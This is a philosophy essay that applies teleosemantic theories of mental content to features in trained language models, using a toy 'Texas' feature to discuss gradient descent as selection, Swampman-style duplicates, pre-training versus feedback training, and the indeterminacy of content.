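After damage to the capital step, the "Texas" feature no longer raises the network's success, yet it is natural to say that the feature still represents Texas. One reason is that the network used the feature successfully before the damage. Teleosemantic theories build on this idea. They hold that a state's content depends on its function, and that its function depends on the past effects that explain why the state exists. *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* traces these theories to work by Ruth Millikan and David Papineau in the mid-1980s.

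### Functions that survive damage

A pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin because earlier glands did so and this helped the animals that had them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) points out that a gland too damaged to secrete melatonin could still have this function. If a gland's function were only what it now tends to do, the damaged gland would have lost it.

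Millikan applies this to content by looking at the mechanism that uses a state, which she calls its consumer. The state's content is the condition that had to hold on past occasions for the consumer to do its job in the way that explains why it exists. When a certain visual state makes a frog shoot out its tongue, the consumers are the parts of the frog that catch and digest what is there. They fed earlier frogs only when there was food where the tongue went, so the state represents food in that place. Gusts of wind often made those frogs miss, but the misses don't help explain why frogs have the mechanism, so the content doesn't have to be a condition that guarantees success.

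Nicholas Shea's theory in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) is easier to apply to networks, because it sets aside beliefs and desires and counts learning as well as evolution as a source of functions. It starts from task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces robustly across a range of inputs and circumstances, and that some process has stabilised. That process could be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to the organism's own survival. An internal state then represents the condition whose correlation with the state most directly explains how the system performed its task functions.

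Whyte's principle covers even actions based on desires nobody has ever had, whereas these historical theories count only successes that occurred and that help explain why the system works as it does. A merely possible wizard who defeats every action based on a belief is not a problem for them, because no wizard interfered with the past successes. Like Blackburn's account, they appeal to what explains the successes, but they also provide a principled way to say which successes matter. A drawback is that they make content depend on the past.

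### Gradient descent as selection

Networks learn by gradient descent. For each batch of examples, the training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight a little in the direction that would lower the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein compare this to natural selection because arrangements of weights that reduce errors are more likely to persist.

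A toy network shows what an update depends on. The network only has to choose between "Austin" and "Baton Rouge". On a prompt about a Texan city, a weight w sets the strength of the "Texas" feature, and a later weight v sets how much each unit of strength adds to the lead of "Austin" over "Baton Rouge". The lead is w × v, and the probability of "Austin" is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−wv)).

If "Austin" is the right answer and the loss is −log p, one update changes the weights as follows, where r is a number that sets the size of the steps:

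change in w = r × (1 − p) × v

change in v = r × (1 − p) × w.

The table shows one update with r = 1 for two networks. In both, w starts at 0.5, but their later steps use the feature in opposite ways.

| | v starts at 1 | v starts at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Austin" before the update | 62% | 38% |
| w after the update | 0.88 | −0.12 |
| v after the update | 1.19 | −0.69 |
| Probability of "Austin" after the update | 74% | 52% |

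The prompt, the right answer and the feature's initial strength are the same in both networks. The update makes the feature stronger in the first and reverses its sign in the second, because the later step uses it differently. If training continues, both weights in the second network become more negative, and a negative strength ends up promoting "Austin". So training fits the feature to what the rest of the network is doing at that moment, and the rest of the network to the feature, rather than selecting the feature in isolation.

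If v were zero, w would not change, because nothing would yet use the feature. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues more generally that selection can give a state content only if the state already has an organised use, so teleosemantics can't explain how the first such use arose. This matters less for a trained network, where the uses already exist. But it does mean that a feature's history can't replace an account of the downstream computation, because that history consists largely of what the computation did.

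Goldstein and Levinstein note that gradient descent differs from natural selection in one important way, since it changes weights in the direction of lower loss, while mutations are random. This probably doesn't matter for Shea's theory, which only requires that feedback about outcomes stabilise the behaviour.

The factor 1 − p is more awkward. It is 0.5 when the network gives the right answer a 50% chance but only 0.01 when that chance is 99%, so most of the change comes from examples the network handles badly. It therefore sounds odd to say that training selected the feature for its successes. A defender can reply that selection also preserves what already works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that natural selection continues after a trait has spread to a whole population, as long as it removes harmful mutations. Similarly, if training on other topics weakened the "Texas"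 feature, the network would make more errors about Texan cities, and the updates from those errors would strengthen the feature again.

### Faults before and after training

Suppose the capital step worked throughout training, and someone then damaged it by pruning the network (removing weights to make it smaller). The feature still represents Texas, even if the damaged step now produces "Baton Rouge" every time the feature is active, because the feature developed in a network that answered "Austin" when the city was in Texas. We couldn't tell from the network's present answers whether the feature or the capital step was wrong, but its history gives us a reason to blame the step without assuming what the feature represents.

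Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, is less simple because it adds to the history. If someone fine-tunes the network on translation and this happens to damage the capital step, the feature's content is unchanged, because training never rewarded the wrong capitals. But if they then fine-tune the damaged network on prompts about Louisiana until the feature is active for Shreveport and New Orleans instead of Dallas, it seems right to say that the feature now represents Louisiana. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the biological parallel of a penguin's flippers, which don't have the function of flight even though selection once shaped its ancestors' forelimbs for flying. Some philosophers therefore count only recent selection. They don't say how recent, and the feature's content may be indeterminate during part of the fine-tuning.

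Training history helps much less when a fault was there from the start. Suppose the output stage has always failed on prompts that end with a stray space. Then every success that shaped the "Texas" feature occurred on a prompt without one. The absence of a stray space helps explain those successes, just as the city's being in Texas does, so that absence is a candidate for part of the feature's content.

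Shea can exclude stray spaces from the feature's content because his theory requires a correlation between the state and what it represents. The feature is equally active with and without a stray space, so it carries no information about spaces. We added the correlation requirement to success semantics as a repair from outside the theory, but it is part of Shea's theory from the beginning. Millikan excludes spaces differently, by requiring that changes in a representation correspond to changes in what it represents. Replacing "Texas" with "California" changes which state the city has to be in for the answer to be right, but the prompt still has to be free of stray spaces. The absence of stray spaces is therefore a background condition for using any of these features.

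Neither requirement reliably deals with a fault peculiar to one feature, such as the overlap between the "Texas" and "opera" directions, which garbled the state whenever both features were active. If the directions overlapped throughout training, all the successes that shaped the "Texas" feature were on texts that weren't about opera. Millikan can't treat the absence of opera as a background condition, because it is no longer required when "Texas" is replaced with "California". Shea can't exclude it either if the "Texas" feature also happens to be weaker in texts about opera. Training would have reduced the overlap if texts about opera in Texas had been common, so such faults are most likely to survive where the training data are sparse.

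On this view, some apparent errors are not errors. If a network has always stored the number of dinner guests as one too low and always added one when writing the answer, neither step is in error, because training fitted each to the other. If someone later adds a step that books a table using the unadjusted number, the new step is in error.

### The same weights without the history

Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being. This "Swampman" would behave just like the original, but no evolution or learning shaped his internal states, so according to teleosemantics they have no content. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an equivalent case for neural networks, in which an untrained model's random starting weights happen to be identical to those of a fully trained model. They accept that the untrained model's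 internal states would represent nothing, because there would be no objective basis for calling some of its outputs correct and others incorrect.

This is hard to believe about the "Texas" feature. The untrained duplicate would output "Austin" when asked about Dallas, and "Sacramento" if we replaced the "Texas" activity with "California" activity. We could use the label "Texas" to predict the duplicate's answers about governors and largest cities. Every experiment on the trained model would give the same result on the duplicate, so if only one of them represents Texas, that difference has no effect on what either network does now. Whyte's theory avoids this problem because it makes content depend only on what a system is disposed to do.

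An ordinary copy of a trained model can inherit the original's history, because the copy's weights have their values as a result of the original's training.

Shea also accepts that a newly formed Swampman would lack settled content, but according to Landau and Keren, he thinks content would develop once the creature began to learn from feedback. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly think that brief fine-tuning could start to give the duplicate's states functions. But fine-tuning would hardly change the weights of a model that already answers well. The duplicate's "Texas" feature could therefore go from representing nothing to representing Texas while barely changing.

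A teleosemanticist can reply that nobody will ever come across such a duplicate, and that a strange result about it is acceptable in a theory designed to explain actual systems. That seems reasonable, but the case also reveals a practical problem. Different courses of training could have led to the same weights, so a researcher who has only a model's weights has to guess at its history from its current behavior.

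### What did pre-training reward?

In the toy update, training rewards the right answer. In pre-training, the first stage of training, p is instead the probability of whichever token comes next. If a novel says that the capital of Texas is Houston, the update makes "Houston" more likely. Williams points out that when the most likely continuation of a text is false, pre-training does nothing to discourage it. So of the three standards of success, low loss seems to fit the training history best. The feature's content could then be "this is text in which 'Austin' is likely to follow a mention of the capital" rather than "the city is in Texas".

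The frog argument supports the rival view, that the content is about text. Frogs snap at little black flying things, but Williams follows Shea in saying that their task is to catch flies, or something nutritious, because that is what made the snapping worthwhile. In pre-training, an answer was worthwhile because it matched what somebody had written, and its truth helped only to the extent that people write what is true.

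Fintan Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* applies Millikan's theory to an algorithm that produces word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to stand for words. His earlier talk on the subject used Word2Vec, a simple method from 2013. One version of Word2Vec predicts which words appear near a given word and adjusts the numbers to improve its predictions. The consumer is the step that makes the predictions, and it succeeds when they are correct. Mallory concludes that the embeddings describe facts about the contexts in which words appear. On this account, the embedding for "Texas" describes how people use the word rather than describing the state itself.

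In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) uses the title term for states that both describe how things are and direct what happens next. Mallory classes embeddings as pushmi-pullyu representations because an embedding stores facts about a word's contexts and also drives the next step of the calculation. He also argues that moving from one embedding to another corresponds to a change in the contexts described, as Millikan requires.

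It isn't clear how far this extends to a feature in a modern language model. Word2Vec has no attention layers and no fine-tuning. Its embedding for a word is the same in every sentence, so the embedding is more like stored knowledge than like a "Texas" feature that is active on one prompt and not on another. Mallory's analysis still shows that a plausible theory of content, applied carefully to a real algorithm, can give contents that are entirely about text.

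### Can text lead to contents about the world?

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's thought experiment makes it seem inevitable that the content of a language model's features is about text. Two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the signals, and eventually answers one of the people in place of the other. The octopus may reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never connected the signal with a coconut. A model trained only on text seems to be in the same position.

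Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that most people have never encountered enriched uranium either, but can think about it because others have told them about it. They argue that language models are connected to the world in a similarly indirect way, through the people who wrote their training data. They agree that this shows only that a model's states can carry information about the world, so they still have to show that carrying it is the function of those states.

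To do so, they distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from the ultimate functions it performs by doing so. They argue that in some domains the efficient way to predict text is to keep track of whatever produced it. Suppose a network has to complete three kinds of sentence about each of 1,000 cities, giving the capital, largest city and governor of the city's state. Storing every completion separately requires 3,000 facts. Storing each city's state, and three facts about each of 50 states, requires only 1,000 + 150 = 1,150. With ten kinds of sentence, the totals are 10,000 and 1,500. Training therefore pushes the network to develop something like a "Texas" feature.

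Coelho Mollo and Millière's main example is Othello-GPT. Researchers altered its internal record of the board so that a piece belonged to the other player, and its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that pre-training gave these states the function of carrying information about the board. But the state of an Othello board follows from the list of moves, so a correct transcript can't be wrong about the board in the way that a sentence about Texas can be false. They accept that games are a special case, and they make the claim about pre-training only for limited domains.

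The efficiency argument also doesn't rule out the rival content. The network benefits from having a single feature for Dallas, Houston and El Paso, but it would benefit in the same way if the feature grouped together mentions of cities that people continue in similar ways. To separate the two, we need text in which a writer gets the facts wrong. Suppose a blogger has written several times that Shreveport is in Texas and is about to name the state's capital. The loss will be lower if the "Texas" feature is active and the network predicts "Austin", even though Shreveport is in Louisiana. If training included many passages like this, it rewarded the network for following the writer's mistaken view.

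Even so, it is hard to describe what the feature contributes here without mentioning Texas. The rival content, spelled out for all the feature's uses, is that "Austin" is likely after a mention of the capital, "Houston" after a mention of the largest city, and so on. The items on this list belong together because they are all facts about Texas. A better candidate is "the writer is treating this as a place in Texas", which is partly about the text and partly about the world. This content explains the low loss on the Shreveport blog as well as on ordinary passages about Dallas.

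Some philosophers would still say that any connection to Texas belongs to the people who wrote the text. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) traces a chain from things in the world through human practice, language and training data to a model's weights and activations. It concludes that if a model refers to anything, its reference derives from ours. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that the important question is whether internal states connect directly to things in the world, but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

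### Training on checked answers

After pre-training, developers usually train a chatbot on judgements of its answers. In the standard method, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the second network's scores become the chatbot's reward. If these people prefer true answers, the chatbot's success depends on the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this gives its internal states functions that concern the world. The chatbot needn't always be right, as long as its states have acquired the function of tracking the facts.

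But people can reward only what they believe to be true. In the earlier case, Poland moves its capital to Kraków and the news spreads slowly. The table shows which answer different kinds of training would reinforce just after the move.

| What training rewards | Answer it reinforces |
|---|---|
| Predicting what most people write | Warsaw |
| Approval from people who haven't heard the news | Warsaw |
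| Matching an answer key from before the move | Warsaw |
| Getting a letter to the government's new offices | Kraków |

So checking answers can replace the rival content "text in which 'Austin' is likely" with another rival, "a question to which the judges would accept 'Austin'".

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe an imaginary network, SmartCredit, which learned to match the credit scores human assessors had given in millions of old cases. It gives an applicant called Lucie a score of 550, and she wants to know what makes this number a measure of her creditworthiness. Cappelen and Dever start from the idea that the answer lies in the network's causal history. But that history contains both the borrowers' creditworthiness and the assessors' opinions of it. If the assessors had always marked people down for liking French films, the network would have been rewarded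 for doing the same, and its low scores for these people would match the assessors' opinions but misrepresent the applicants' creditworthiness.

The developers' intention to build a model that gives true answers might settle what counts as success, since Shea allows deliberate design to give a system task functions. Explaining a feature's content this way isn't circular, but the content is then partly borrowed from the developer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory of where content ultimately comes from can't rely on anyone's intentions, because intentions already have content.

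Training with tools can make success depend less on anyone's opinion. A model that has to get a letter delivered fails if it sends the letter to the wrong city, whatever the judges believe. But using a tool isn't enough by itself, as Coelho Mollo and Millière show with two robotic systems. SayCan uses a language model to break instructions into steps, but the results of the robot's actions never change the language model, so the robot adds nothing to what the model's states represent. RT-2's developers trained the model itself to control a robot, which could give its states new functions connected with the objects the robot handles.

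The same restriction applies to individual features. In the toy network, an update changed w only because the later step was using the feature. If no question in fine-tuning leads the network to use its "Texas" feature, that feature gains no new successes, and its content remains whatever pre-training made it. Coelho Mollo and Millière accordingly limit their claim to subjects on which fine-tuning emphasised accuracy.

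They also consider a model that is only pre-trained but happens to have the same weights as one that was also fine-tuned. Its states would have only the contents that pre-training can provide. If pre-training yields contents about text and fine-tuning yields contents about the world, the same feature could represent a kind of text in the first model and Texas in the second.

### Conditions that always go together

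Even if training did reward true answers, every Texan city in the examples was also in the state whose capital is Austin, so both conditions were present at every success. Bergman (2021) says that simpler versions of teleosemantics tend to have an indeterminacy problem, meaning that they fail to assign a unique content to a representation.

The two conditions would differ if Texas moved its capital to Houston. Asked about Dallas, the network would still answer "Austin", which would now be wrong. If the feature represents "the city is in Texas", it is still right and the step from the state to its capital is out of date, but if it represents "the city is in the state whose capital is Austin", the feature itself is wrong. Past success at naming capitals favours neither description. But if the network also learned to name governors, the first description is better, because success at naming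 a governor never depended on where the capital was.

The philosopher Frances Egan thinks scientists make such choices for convenience. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (Heemskerk, 2025) illustrates her view with a brain area whose activity correlates with faces, but also with face-like shapes and with two dots above a curved line. According to Egan, researchers say the area represents faces because this helps readers see why the research matters. She thinks the explanation of how the brain works would be complete without the label.

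Heemskerk replies that the system limits the choice through what it can tell apart and what its later parts can extract from the activity. He agrees with Egan that content is part of the explanation only if different content would mean a change in what the system does or how it does it. By this standard, if a network has only named capitals, the choice between "in Texas" and "in the state whose capital is Austin" reflects the person choosing. If the network also names governors, the difference affects which answers it gets right after the capital moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière go further and regard traditional worries about exact content as misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations.

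That may be too relaxed when the two contents imply different errors. Suppose a robot was trained only on scenes in which the object to fetch was a red mug. It now has to fetch a blue bowl but reaches for a nearby red mug, and the feature that guides its reach is active for the mug. Training rewarded fetching the right object, and red mugs mattered only because they were the right ones, so an account like Millikan's favours "this is the object to fetch", which makes the feature wrong. But the feature can only pick out red mugs, so Heemskerk's emphasis on what a system can tell apart favours "this is a red mug", which is true. On that reading, the mistake lies in the later step that reaches for red mugs.

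Both descriptions fit the robot's training and its present behaviour. If the network also used the feature to describe scenes in words, and called the object "a red mug", we would have a reason in the network itself to prefer the second description. Without another such use, the choice depends on which theory of content we apply.
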